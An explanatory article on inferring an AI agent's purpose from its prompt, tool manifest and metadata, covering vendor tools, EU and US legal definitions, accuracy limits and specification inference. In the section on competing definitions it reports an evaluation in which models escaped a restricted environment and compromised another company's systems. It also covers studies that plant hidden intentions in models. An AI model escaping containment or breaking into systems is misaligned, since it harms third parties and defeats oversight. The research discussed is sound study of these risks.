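# Can an AI agent's purpose be inferred from its configuration?

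## What is an agent's configuration, and who reads a purpose from it?

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model works through a task by calling tools, such as a database search or an email service, and using the results to choose each next step. The same model can run a travel planner, a coding assistant or a help desk. These agents differ mostly in their configuration, which consists of the instructions the model receives, the tools it may call, and the labels under which users and administrators find the agent. A configuration artifact is any part of the configuration that a person or a program can read before the agent runs.

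Many people now read these artifacts to find out what an agent is for. A security team with thousands of agents cannot try out each one, and neither can an app store or a researcher who counts agents across the internet, so they read the text and the tool list and infer a purpose, such as "answers customer questions" or "reconciles invoices". How reliable this inferred purpose is depends on who wrote the artifacts, what they left out, and what the reader means by "purpose".

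### A support agent and its artifacts

Order Helper is an invented example of a customer-support agent at an online shop. Dana Reyes, from the shop's customer operations team, set it up on a commercial agent platform.

| Artifact | Content | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Order Helper | Dana |
| Description | "Helps customers with their orders." | Dana |
| System prompt | "You are a friendly assistant for our shop. Answer customers' questions about the status of their orders. If you cannot help, offer to pass the question to a colleague." | Dana |
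| Tool manifest | `get_order`, `search_help_pages`, `send_email`, `update_billing_record` | The developers of the order, help, mail and billing systems |
| Creator metadata | Author: Dana Reyes, Customer Operations. Created: 3 March 2026 | Mostly the platform, automatically |

The system prompt holds the natural-language instructions that the model receives on every run, and it comes closest to a job description. Silverfort's *AI agent intent, explained* (2026), a blog post by a security company, lists four platforms' names for it: "instruction" on Amazon's Bedrock, "system instruction" at Google, "Instructions" in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, and the file CLAUDE.md in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. CLAUDE.md is a context file, which gives a coding agent standing instructions about a software project.

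These fields can be long or very short. For agents in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft requires a name of at most 100 characters, a description of at most 1,000 and instructions of at most 8,000. Its sample "Repairs agent" has one sentence of description and one of instructions. In the business software described in Veeva's *Agent*, a field named "objective" both describes what the agent is intended to do and serves as its system prompt. A wrong sentence there, unlike one in a label that only people read, changes how the agent runs, so the builder has some reason to keep the text accurate.

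The tool manifest lists the tools that the agent can call, each with a name, a description and an input schema, which is a formal statement of the parameters that the tool accepts. Dana chose the four tools but wrote none of the entries. Entries like these often come from servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which servers offer tools to agents. In the format set out in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the billing tool might look like this:

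```json
{
  "name": "update_billing_record",
  "description": "Update a customer's billing record",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "customer_id": { "type": "string" },
      "field": { "type": "string" },
      "value": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["customer_id", "field", "value"]
  }
}
```

The description sounds routine, but the schema accepts any field and any value. As far as this entry shows, the tool could correct a postcode or change the amount a customer owes. The specification also allows annotations, optional notes on how a tool behaves, which client software is supposed to treat as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The list of tools may vary with the requester's credentials, so an auditor may not see the same manifest as the agent.

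The writing in these entries is uneven. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), a study of MCP server descriptions, describes them as short and varied, with no established standard. Developers may also have help from AI in writing them. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, looked for traces of AI coding agents in the servers' public repositories. The share of new servers with such traces rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. A trace shows that an AI system helped to build the server, but not that it wrote the tool descriptions.

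Order Helper has no agent skills, but many agents do. A skill is an installable package of metadata, instructions and optional code. *Authoring Agent Skills* (Destefanis, 2026) describes the format as a folder with a file called SKILL.md, whose header gives a name and a description and whose body gives the instructions. At the start of a session the model receives only the header. It loads the body when a task seems to match the description, so the description both documents the skill for people and triggers its use by the model. An inventory that records only the headers will miss the instructions the agent follows after loading a skill.

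### Five things that "purpose" can mean

Ask five people around the shop what Order Helper is for, and each could give a different answer and be right.

Someone who reads the system prompt will say that the agent's purpose is to tell customers where their orders are. This is the stated purpose, the job that the configuration gives the agent. Dana, the builder, also wanted the agent to refund the delivery charge when a parcel arrives late. She attached the billing tool for that reason but never got round to adding the rule to the prompt. The builder's intent is everything the builder wanted the agent to do, whether or not she wrote it down.

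The database administrator looks at the permissions and sees an agent that can rewrite any customer's billing record and email anyone. Everything that the agent's tools, credentials and permissions let it do is its scope of access. The support manager reads the logs, which record actual behaviour, and sees an agent that spends most of its day explaining the returns policy, because customers keep asking about it, and has not yet issued a refund. A customer in the chat window wants an invoice made out to her employer, and to her, that is the agent's purpose for the session.

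Someone who read only the prompt would call the billing tool excessive, while someone who read only the tool manifest might think Order Helper was meant to handle accounts. Neither could recover the late-parcel rule, because Dana never wrote it down.

An agent can also have access to sources that its configuration doesn't name. In Microsoft's manifest, a builder can let an agent search files in OneDrive and SharePoint, and name the sources it may use. If the builder names none, the agent can search all OneDrive and SharePoint sources in the organisation. Someone skimming the manifest would find no named sources and might well conclude that the agent can access very little.

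The organisation that deploys an agent can also narrow its job. *Governing AI Agent Behavior* (Copty, Haiby and Hen, 2026) gives the example of a travel assistant that its developer built to help people plan trips. The business that adopts it assigns it to customers travelling to France and forbids it to book or pay for anything. If those limits are in a policy document and nobody copies them into the prompt, the configuration will suggest a wider purpose than the agent has.

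### Why people infer a purpose

The most obvious reason to infer agents' purposes from their configurations is that an organisation can have too many agents to review manually. Microsoft has hundreds of thousands operating internally, according to RCPmag's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026). Its registry, Agent 365, automatically collects metadata including each agent's owner, the platform that produced it, its lifecycle state and its intended users. In *What's New in Agent 365*, Pozin and Baroudi (2026) add descriptions, permissions and tools to the list, but note that some platforms supply only some of the fields. The registry also identifies ownerless agents, whose creators, Microsoft explains elsewhere, have left the organisation. There may be nobody left to ask about these agents, so the artifacts become the main evidence of what the builder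 wanted.

Access reviews need a purpose for a different reason, because whether a permission is excessive depends on the agent's job. Cyera's *You classified your data. Now classify your agents* (2026), a post by another security vendor, begins with a customer asking whether a request to a fifth table was intended, after a thousand requests had touched the same four. Cyera's product labels each of an agent's capabilities (read, write, execute, irreversible and so on) and shows them beside the agent's purpose. The company says labels made by hand become outdated within weeks.

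Reviewers worry about cases like one in *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group. In that case, a support agent with access to personal data chains its customer database, knowledge base and email tools in ways nobody foresaw, and sends sensitive records outside the company. Order Helper has the tools to do much the same, though nothing in its system prompt suggests this.

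App stores read configurations before they list anything. Anthropic reviews software when it is submitted to its directories and on an ongoing basis afterward. For connectors, the MCP servers that link its Claude models to outside services, Anthropic requires accurate descriptions, and every tool must have a title and an annotation that marks it as read-only or destructive. Its developer checklist covers how to split, name, annotate and describe tools. Visitors to a store see less information than its reviewers, since a public listing may show the name and description but not the instructions.

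Governments and researchers use the same kind of text to monitor the whole market. Stein collected 177,436 tools from public MCP servers and had a language model sort them by the work they support and by whether they read data, analyse it or change something in the outside world. Weighted by downloads, the share of tools that change something rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. A download shows interest in a tool but does not prove that any agent has called it. The project included a trial with the UK's financial authorities, who wanted to track agents that can make transactions.

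### How one vendor does it

Silverfort sells a product built around "declared intent", its term for the stated purpose. Its post explains how the product works, and Order Helper shows what each step would produce.

1. The software reads the platform's instruction field. For Order Helper this is the three-sentence system prompt.
2. It produces a short summary in a standard form, so that every agent in the inventory has a purpose line. Here the line might read "Answers customer questions about order status".
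3. It assembles the scope of access: the agent's tools, connected systems, credentials and effective permissions.
4. It compares the two and reports access beyond what the purpose "would reasonably require", with the widest gaps first. Silverfort's own example of a mismatch is a support agent that answers questions about order status and can also write to a billing database, so Order Helper would appear on the list. An agent whose purpose is missing or too generic counts as a finding in itself.
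5. While the agent runs, the software checks each action against the declared purpose, the access and the agent's history. An unusual action can lead to a request for human approval, or the software can block it.

Silverfort itself cautions that the purpose is "declared, not verified". It reflects whatever the builder wrote, which may be accurate, inaccurate or vague. In the Order Helper example, the alert about the billing tool would be correct about the text but wrong about what Dana intended, since she added the tool on purpose. It would still be worth raising, because someone would then ask her about the tool, and the late-parcel rule might finally get into the prompt. The alert would become a problem if the reviewer removed the tool without asking.

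The post is a vendor's account of its own product and gives no figures on how often the alerts are right. Judging that would require the software's precision (the share of flagged agents that should be flagged), recall (the share of agents that should be flagged that it does flag) and false-positive rate (the share of agents that should not be flagged that it flags). If 10 of 100 agents have excessive access and the software flags 12 agents, 8 of them correctly, then precision is 8 out of 12 (67%), recall is 8 out of 10 (80%) and the false-positive rate is 4 out of 90 (about 4%). In an inventory of 200,000 agents with the same proportions, that false-positive rate would lead to 8,000 needless reviews.

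### Competing definitions of purpose and intent

Silverfort reports that the research firm Gartner added "intent-based access control" to its 2026 survey of identity technologies and put its market penetration below 1%. The first obstacle Gartner lists is confusion over whose intent is meant. The literature shows the same confusion, with different authors using the same two words for different things.

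Steinacker and Hayagreevan draw the sharpest distinction between purpose and intent. Their paper extends an earlier report, *Governing AI Agents* (2026), which treats agents as a distinct class of digital identity. In their scheme, purpose is declared as part of the agent's identity record, and the organisation manages it over the agent's lifetime, with an auditable trail of every change. Intent is a signal that software infers during a single session. They leave seven problems open and consider "granularity" the most pressing for anyone who wants to build such a system. The term seems to refer to how finely a purpose should be stated. For Order Helper, "customer support" would cover refunds, while "order status" would not.

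Forrester, another research firm, argues that no one can read intent off an instruction. "A prompt is not intent," its analysts write. They define an agent's intent as a relationship between the objective someone assigned, the constraints on it, and the actions the agent chooses over time. Their example is an OpenAI evaluation in which models given a benchmark to complete escaped a restricted environment and compromised the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Forrester notes that the objective was never to hack anyone, so a reader of the assigned task would have had no reason to expect the break-in.

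Microsoft researchers take a position somewhere between these. In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026) distinguish organisational, role and developer intent, and rank them in that order when they conflict. They don't treat user intent as trusted, but as something to check against the other three. They define developer intent as the purpose "embodied in" an agent's instructions, tools, knowledge sources and workflows. A reader can extract this kind of intent from the configuration, so it is narrower than what the developer may have wanted.

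| Source | Term | Nearest of the five meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Silverfort | Declared intent | Stated purpose |
| Gartner, as Silverfort reports it | Intent | What the user wants in a session |
| Steinacker and Hayagreevan | Purpose | Stated purpose, held in the identity record |
| Steinacker and Hayagreevan | Intent | No exact match: a signal inferred during a session |
| Copty and colleagues | Developer intent | Stated purpose, plus what the tools and data sources imply |
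| Forrester | Maker intent | Builder's intent |
| Forrester | Agent intent | Actual behaviour |

The law has its own notion of "intended purpose", which is different again.

Much of the disagreement is about words. Silverfort can be right that a prompt records what a builder wrote, and Forrester can be right that it does not settle what the agent will do. The two claims conflict when a reader treats the stated purpose as evidence of what the builder wanted or how the agent will behave. Copty and colleagues assume that the configuration and policies they read are authentic, but not that they are complete. They note that many system prompts call an agent an HR assistant or a travel planner without specifying which tasks, tools or data fall outside the job. In some of their test cases, they deliberately include limits in the organisation's policies but leave them out of the configuration, so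 that nobody could reconstruct the agent's full purpose from the configuration alone.

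## How could anyone tell whether an inferred purpose is right?

Suppose a language model reads Order Helper's artifacts and returns the line "Answers customers' questions about order status". To check that line, a person needs a correct answer to compare it with, which could come from several sources.

| Standard of correctness | Correct answer for Order Helper | Mark for the line |
|---|---|---|
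| Dana's own account | Order status, and refunds of the delivery charge on late parcels | Incomplete |
| Independent annotators who read the artifacts | Order status, most likely | Right |
| Observed use | Mainly explaining the returns policy | Wrong |
| A legal definition | Whatever the law in question accepts as evidence | Depends on the law |

If a vendor claims that its software infers purposes with 90% accuracy, the figure means little until the vendor names the standard.

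### Builders, annotators and logs

Asking the builder is the only way to learn what they never wrote down, but their account can be hard to get or unreliable. Some builders have left the organisation, and others will have forgotten why they attached a tool two years ago. A builder whose agent has too much access has a reason to invent a justification, and one who set up an agent to steal data will lie.

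Researchers who study intent often work without the builder's own account. For example, *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) defines developer intent as the purpose behind a change to a program. It tests whether a model can predict that intent from the developer's conversation with an AI assistant, the change's title and summary, and linked documents. The model is not given the code change itself, since using it would make the reasoning circular. But a member of the research team, not the developer, wrote the "ground truth" for each change, using much of the same material. A language model then scored how similar the prediction was to that ground truth. A high score would show that the model and the researcher interpreted the documents in the same way, but both could still be wrong about what the developer intended.

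Independent annotators are easier to find than builders, and they can work carefully. For *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), the first author labelled code changes by their main intent, following a written guide and without seeing any classifier's output. The 618 labels used in the validation gave a confusion matrix, which shows how often a classifier assigns each label to each true intent. The researchers could then correct the overall share of each intent for the classifier's errors. An organisation could do the same for an inventory of agents. This would improve its totals (such as "about 30% of our agents do sales work") but wouldn't identify which individual labels were wrong.

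Annotators are limited because they read the same artifacts as the software they are checking. No annotator would come up with Dana's late-parcel rule, so a model that missed it would lose no marks on an annotated test set. Annotators are also not always independent of each other. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, one person labelled the subject area and audience of 100 software projects, and a second person accepted or changed those labels. People tend to accept a label that is already there, so this procedure can produce more agreement than if two people had labelled the projects independently.

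Logs of observed use aren't written to impress anyone, but someone still has to interpret them. *An Empirical Study of Proactive Coding Assistants in Real-World Software Development* (2026) draws on activity traces from 1,246 industry developers and acknowledges that intent in such traces "cannot be directly observed". The researchers had a language model propose intents from signals such as large edits and requests to an AI assistant, and experts then corrected the proposals. Logs also omit any job that has not come up yet, such as Order Helper's refunds, and they don't separate misuse from intended use. If many customers had Order Helper write their children's school essays, essay writing would look like one of its main purposes.

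### Two legal definitions

Lawmakers needed a way to establish a product's purpose long before AI agents existed, because that purpose determines which rules apply. European and American law allow different evidence of it.

Article 3(12) of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines "intended purpose" as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use. The provider must have specified that use in its instructions for use, its promotional or sales materials and statements, or its technical documentation. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name.

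The definition in Article 3(12) is still current. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). It rewrites the definition of "safety component" and adds definitions of small and mid-sized companies, but does not change Article 3(12) (Council of the European Union, 2026).

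The Article's list does not clearly cover system prompts. "Instructions for use" inform the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, whereas a prompt instructs the model. On a plain reading, a prompt counts only if the provider publishes it or includes it in its documentation. If the shop is Order Helper's provider, refunds for late parcels probably fall outside the intended purpose, because no document mentions them.

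This reliance on the provider's own words meant that companies could try to reduce their exposure to regulation by excluding high-risk uses in their usage policies. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, reported that some providers of general-purpose systems were already doing so. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make this harder. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it. And if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable without consistently limiting it, its intended purpose will be deemed to include high-risk uses, especially ones that are feasible and foreseeable given what the system can do. This gives providers a reason to write clearly. The guidelines are not binding, and the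 final version is due by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026).

For one prohibition, the Omnibus goes beyond the provider's documents. A company may not market an AI system whose intended purpose is to generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Even if the documents don't mention that use, the ban also applies when the system's design, training or capabilities make such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

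American law on medical devices allows wider evidence from the start. Under section 801.4 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, intended use means the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for labelling the device. A regulator may establish that intent from what those people say or write, from the device's design or composition, and from the circumstances in which they distribute it. The section's current wording, in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), dates from August 2021 and was still in force in July 2026. The law firm Sidley, in *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021), quotes the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as explaining that composition includes a product's characteristics.

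The rule is a useful model for interpreting a shop's support agent, though it doesn't apply to one. The tool manifest is part of an agent's design, so under a similar rule the billing tool would be evidence that Dana intended more than the prompt mentions. A reader could correctly infer that Order Helper was meant to change billing records, but not whether those changes were for refunds or something else.

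Under the rule, a firm's knowledge that people use its device for something it neither labels nor advertises can also be evidence of intent. But if the device is authorised, knowing that health care providers use it in an unapproved way does not, on its own, show that the firm intends that use. FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* (2021) recounts how the FDA kept and arguably strengthened the knowledge provision in 2017, met fierce opposition, and proposed new wording in 2020, which became the present rule.

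Both definitions exist to assign responsibility, which limits their use as a measure of accuracy. Under Article 3(12), a builder who forgets to document a use and one who conceals it can end up with the same intended purpose. The law firm White & Case complains in its *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) that the Act does not explain whose intention counts when a company has to foresee misuse, or whether anyone may infer an unstated intention. Article 3(12) answers the first objection by naming the provider. The second objection is stronger, and the draft guidelines only partly answer it.

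### A limit on any reader

Two agents with different purposes can have the same configuration, and a reader who sees only the configuration cannot tell them apart. This limits how accurate any reader can be, even when everyone agrees on the standard for judging an inference.

To calculate the ceiling, let Pr(p, c) be the probability that an agent picked at random has purpose p and configuration c. The reader assigns one purpose to each configuration, and does best by always choosing the most common one. The highest possible accuracy is therefore

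max accuracy = Σ_c max_p Pr(p, c)

which means: for each configuration, take the probability of its most common purpose, and add these up. Statisticians call the shortfall from 100% the Bayes error.

Suppose 100 agents have identical configurations, but 60 do customer support, 30 do sales and 10 quietly collect customer data. Someone who sees only the configuration and always answers "support" is right about 60 agents, and no other strategy has a higher expected accuracy. Guessing in proportion to the true shares is right 46% of the time on average (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). But always answering "support" misses all ten data collectors, the agents a security team would most like to find. For that team, "60% support, 30% sales, 10% data collection" is a more useful answer than the single most likely label.

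A better model can't raise the limit, but more evidence can. Suppose the inventory also records the department of each agent's creator, with these invented figures:

| Creator's department | Support | Sales | Data collection | Best answer | Agents correctly labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer operations | 54 | 6 | 4 | Support | 54 |
| Sales | 6 | 24 | 6 | Sales | 24 |
| Total | 60 | 30 | 10 | | 78 |

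The limit rises from 60% to 78% because the extra fact changes the best answer for one of the groups. Evidence can be informative without changing the best answer. Suppose the agents created before June include 35 for support, 15 for sales and 3 for data collection, and the later ones include 25, 15 and 7. The later agents are more than twice as likely to be data collectors, but "support" is still the best answer in both groups, so the limit stays at 60%. Extra evidence never lowers the limit, since a reader can ignore it.

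Imitation does lower the limit on accuracy. Suppose the same 100 agents start out with three distinct configurations, one for each purpose. A good reader could then label all of them correctly. If the ten data collectors copy the support configuration, 70 agents now share it, and 60 of them do support. The sales agents are still recognisable, so the limit falls to 60 + 30 = 90%, and all ten errors are data collectors labelled as support agents. If the sales team then builds its agents from the same support template, perhaps just to save time, the limit drops to the original 60%.

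The probabilities in the formula have to cover all the builders who might have written a given configuration, not just those whose agents appear on a list of real agents. Hardly any two real prompts match word for word, so applying the formula directly to such a list would leave one agent per configuration and wrongly put the limit at 100%. Nobody can count all those builders, but groups of nearly identical configurations would give a rough estimate.

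The limit also depends on what counts as correct. If the correct answer is the purpose stated in the configuration, then agents with identical configurations have the same correct answer, and a perfect reader scores 100% even if their builders wanted different things.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Because correct answers are rarely available, many studies report how often two readers agree. In the example of the 100 identical agents, two readers who both answer "support" every time always agree, but they are correct for 60% of the agents.

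Researchers sometimes know the correct answers, so they can report both how often annotators agree with each other and how often they are right. In *Drift-Bench* (2026), two people assigned each of 198 agent responses to one of five persona types that a simulator had been told to use. They agreed on 81.3% of the responses. One matched the simulator's settings 86.9% of the time and the other 81.3%. Agreement and accuracy were close here, but no one could have known that from the agreement figure alone.

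Agreement can also be high by chance when one label is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It can be low even when raw agreement is high, as in the human checks in *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers. Two people judged whether a user had raised each requirement and whether the agent had engaged with it, and the researchers compared their answers with a language model's. Raw agreement was between 84.7% and 97.2%, but kappa was only 0.20 to 0.55. The model had marked 95.8% of requirements as "engaged". Two people who each applied that label at random to 95.8% of items would agree on about 92% of them. Raw agreement would also be high by chance in an inventory where nearly every agent counts as "productivity".

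*Unknown Unknowns* (2026) gets around the shortage of correct answers by inducing hidden intentions in some language models under laboratory conditions, so its researchers knew which responses came from a manipulated model. Three annotators who did not know the answers then labelled a tenth of the data. The researchers measured how well the annotators agreed with one another and, separately, how often their majority vote was correct, which was above 95% in most categories. This method can test inferences about hidden purposes, where asking the builder is useless, but only those the researchers thought to plant.

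### The right category can be too broad

"Customer support" is a correct label for Order Helper under most standards, but it is not enough to decide whether the agent should keep its billing tool. A usable description has to cover the scope of the job. For example, Copty and colleagues' "intent profile" has five parts: the agent's mission, the tasks it may perform, the tools it may use and under what conditions, the data it may touch, and the behaviour that its deployers prohibit.

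Precision of this kind lowers accuracy. Suppose that 35 of the 60 support agents among the 100 identical agents only answer questions, while the other 25 also issue refunds. A reader's best answer is then "support, questions only", which is right for 35 of the 100. The limit on accuracy falls from 60% for the broad category to 35% for the narrower one, though neither the agents nor the reader has changed.

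Studies that label what agents do, rather than what they are for, have found a similar drop. For *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), three AI models labelled records of agents' runs using the same codebook. All three gave the same action and sub-action to 330 of 523 matched passages, or 63%. In another set of records, agreement was high for broad actions and lower at finer levels. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) compares a model with a human annotator on 56 steps and reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.45 for broad groups of behaviour and 0.30 for sub-actions. The sample is small, and labelling behaviour is a different task from inferring a purpose. Still, a published accuracy figure for broad categories is best treated as an upper bound on how well the same reader would describe scope.

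### The missing benchmark

No published benchmark seems to score the inferred purposes of agents against their builders' own accounts. The closest is by Copty and colleagues, with 887 test interactions across 35 agents. A classifier has to label each interaction as benign, out of scope, abusive or malicious for the agent that receives it. The classifier's average F1 across the four classes was 45% with the raw policies and configuration, and 79% with an extracted intent profile instead. Its score on out-of-scope requests rose from 8% to 76%.

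This is good evidence that a structured statement of purpose helps software judge requests, but it does not establish that the statement is correct. The researchers never score the profiles themselves, and they had no builders to ask, since a language model wrote the 35 agents' configurations to a predetermined design. They could usefully compare each profile with that design, but a model that writes a configuration from a specification is unlikely to leave out the late-parcel rule the way Dana did.

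A benchmark that filled the gap would need the following:

1. Real agents from several platforms, including dull internal ones and copies of templates. A random sample of 385 gives a margin of error of about five percentage points at 95% confidence, the size that *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* used for its first round of labels. Comparing platforms would take more.
2. An account from each builder, collected soon after the agent is set up and before the builder sees any inferred purpose. It should cover the agent's tasks, the reason for each tool, the permitted data and anything the agent must not do. Asking some builders again a few weeks later would show how stable their accounts are. Confidentiality would help, because builders may be reluctant to admit to their employer that a permission has no purpose.
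3. A copy of the configuration from the same day, released in layers: the name alone, then the description, the prompt, the tool manifest and the creator metadata. Researchers at Meta took a similar approach to the intent behind code changes in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026). They began with only the code, title and summary, so that they could later measure what richer sources added.
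4. A mark on every part of the builder's account that appears nowhere in the configuration. Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026), in *DevIntent*, did something comparable for 49 programming problems, removing known constraints from the prompt and keeping them as hidden tests. Two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 4.1, passed over 92% of the visible tests but violated the hidden intent in 54.5% and 63.5% of problems. Scoring the written and unwritten parts separately would distinguish poor reading from missing information.
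5. A second run in which the reader also gets the missing information, as in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026), which gives agents the same task with partial and with full instructions. If a reader does badly even with everything in front of it, the configuration isn't to blame.
6. Separate scores for the broad category and for each part of the scope, with credit for answering "cannot tell" when the configuration leaves a point open. A reader that always names the most common purpose should serve as the baseline.

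Honest builders would supply most of this, but they would not supply the data collectors. The organisers would have to commission those agents, with their purpose concealed, and mix them in with the rest. They would also have to disclose the proportion, because the accuracy limit depends on it.

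## What has research on programs shown about recovering what software was meant to do?

Researchers have worked for at least 25 years on specification inference, which means recovering a statement of what a program should do from its code, its runs or its documentation. They already have thousands of example programs with descriptions, tests, known bugs and corrected versions, which is much of what a benchmark for agents would need.

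Suppose the checkout at Order Helper's shop uses this function to work out a member's discount:

```python
def discount(years):
    """Percentage off: 5 for each year of membership, up to half price."""
    return min(5 * years, 60)
```

The shop's managers asked for 5% off per year of membership, up to 50%. The developer copied their rule into the description on the second line, then typed 60 instead of 50 on the third. Members of ten years or less get the right discount, but anyone with 12 years or more gets 60% off. The intent is the 50% limit the managers wanted, while the implementation is what the code does, which is to stop at 60%. A specification should record the intent, for example as the postcondition "the result is never above 50". A postcondition is a condition that must hold when a function finishes.

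### Observing runs

Daikon is a tool that infers properties from records of a program's runs. As Engler, Chen and colleagues explain in *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001), it starts with a stock of simple hypotheses, such as "this variable never changes" or "this variable is always smaller than that one". It checks each hypothesis against every recorded run and discards any that a run violates. Whatever survives becomes the inferred specification. Here are four hypotheses about the discount function and three runs:

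| Run | Result | "Always the same" | "5 × years" | "At most 50" | "At most 60" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 10 | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| 10 years | 50 | Discarded | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| 15 years | 60 | | Discarded | Discarded | Kept |

The third run violates the correct rule, "at most 50", so Daikon reports "at most 60", which reflects the bug. If testers had never tried a membership longer than ten years, Daikon would have reported the correct limit, but only because no test had run the faulty code.

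Inferred properties can also be too specific to the recorded runs. In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) ran Daikon on a function that returns the absolute value of a number. A typical postcondition was that if the input was one of three observed values, the result was one of three observed outputs. This is true but doesn't specify the result for any other input.

### Mining patterns

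Engler and colleagues wanted to find bugs in operating systems whose rules nobody had written down. They reasoned that if thousands of pieces of code do something the same way, the majority is probably right and an exception is probably a mistake. Their method has four steps:

1. A researcher writes a template with gaps, such as "a call to <a> must come with a call to <b>".
2. Software fills the gaps with names from the code. One result might be "a call to `lock` must come with a call to `unlock`".
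3. The software treats each of these rules as true, checks it throughout the code, and counts the places that obey it and the places that break it.
4. It ranks the violations. If 999 of 1,000 calls obey a rule, the one exception goes near the top of the list. A person reads down the list and stops when most of the entries are coincidences.

The method found hundreds of bugs in Linux and OpenBSD. It also recovered ten to a hundred times more rules than the researchers had specified by hand in earlier work.

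Suppose the shop has 40 functions that calculate different kinds of discount, and all except the membership discount stop at 50%. A miner with the template "discounts stop at <n>%" would flag the membership discount as a probable bug, using the other 39 functions as evidence of what the managers wanted. If there were no other functions, the miner would have nothing to compare it with, and if the developers had copied the faulty line into most of them, it would flag the correct ones.

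Some mistakes can be found without any counting. One Linux driver checked whether a pointer was null (pointed to no data) and, if it was, tried to read data through it. Either the check or the read had to be wrong. Engler and colleagues point out that a contradiction reveals an error even when you don't know which half is correct.

### Asking a language model

Language models can read a program's description as well as its code. *Beyond Basic Specifications?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure as a loop of guessing, verifying and refining. The model reads the program and proposes conditions in a formal language. Software called a verifier then tries to prove that the code satisfies each condition on every possible input. If some conditions fail, the system deletes them or has a model rewrite them using the error messages, and the loop starts again.

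From the discount code alone, the model would most likely propose "at most 60", which the verifier would prove. If the model were also given the words "up to half price", it might propose "at most 50". The verifier would reject that condition, because a member of 15 years gets 60% off. A system that deletes failed conditions would lose the correct rule, and one that rewrites them would encourage the model to change 50 to 60. The loop works well if the code is right, but when the code is wrong it favours conditions that describe the bug.

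Without the description, even a skilled reader of the function couldn't tell whether the 60% limit was intended, because a shop that wanted that limit would have written the same line.

### Whether models follow the bug or the intent

A language model also knows about other programs, which can help it detect a mistake that can't be identified from the code alone. Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson (2025) tested this in *Seeking Specifications* on 50 C programs, ranging from textbook exercises such as binary search to famous algorithms. They planted a subtle bug in a copy of each program and made versions with meaningless function names. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, then produced three specifications for each version, nearly 600 in all.

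Judging by its reasoning, the model worked out what the program was for in all but three cases, even without helpful names. It noticed the planted bug in 110 of 150 attempts on the programs that kept their names. The famous algorithms were harder, and it noticed the bug in 9 of 30 attempts. For one of them, a method of adding numbers with less rounding error, the model identified the algorithm at once but then spent most of its reasoning on what there was to specify.

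The model specified the buggy behaviour even when it had noticed the bug. For example, one planted bug made a palindrome checker start comparing one position past the last letter of the word. The model's reasoning described the code as incorrect, but the model still specified the faulty behaviour, on the grounds that the task was to annotate the code as given. It did the same in every piece of reasoning the researchers examined. When they told it that the code might contain bugs and asked for the intended behaviour, its specifications moved closer to the intent.

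Granberry and colleagues say in their introduction that models almost always targeted the intended behaviour, but their detailed results support this only for the revised instructions. They also don't count how many specifications followed the intent under either set of instructions. Still, the experiment shows that a model can recognise what a program is for and write down something else, depending on what it has been asked to do.

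In the three cases where the model failed to recognise the intent, the bug had made the program resemble a different but coherent one. The discount function has the same problem, because a discount that stops at 60% is sensible and nothing in the code would make a reader suspect a mistake.

### Consistent, complete and still wrong

Many studies measure a specification against the code. In *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?*, Le-Cong, Le and Murray (2025) define two standards for doing this. A specification is consistent if everything in it is true of the program, and complete if it includes every true property of the function. They test consistency with a verifier. To estimate completeness, they make many slightly broken copies of the program, called mutants, and measure the share that the specification rejects. The specification "The result is a number" is consistent with the discount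 function but far from complete, because it would accept almost any broken version.

The researchers' benchmark has 700 Java programs that they checked by hand against written descriptions. The best combination of model and prompt produced a specification that the verifier could prove for 16.6% of the programs. Those specifications were quite thorough, rejecting about 90% of the mutants. When the researchers rewrote a program without changing what it did, for example by renaming variables, models that had succeeded on the original failed on the new version in 27% to 39% of cases.

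Misu and colleagues tested newer models on 120 programs from the same benchmark. Their agent, which ran on gpt-6.1-sol and could consult the verifier as it worked, wrote specifications that passed the verifier for 87% of the programs. But only 25% of the programs got a specification that also held on most valid runs and rejected most wrong outputs. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also scored 25% on this stricter test, and 41% when it could see its scores on a separate set of examples.

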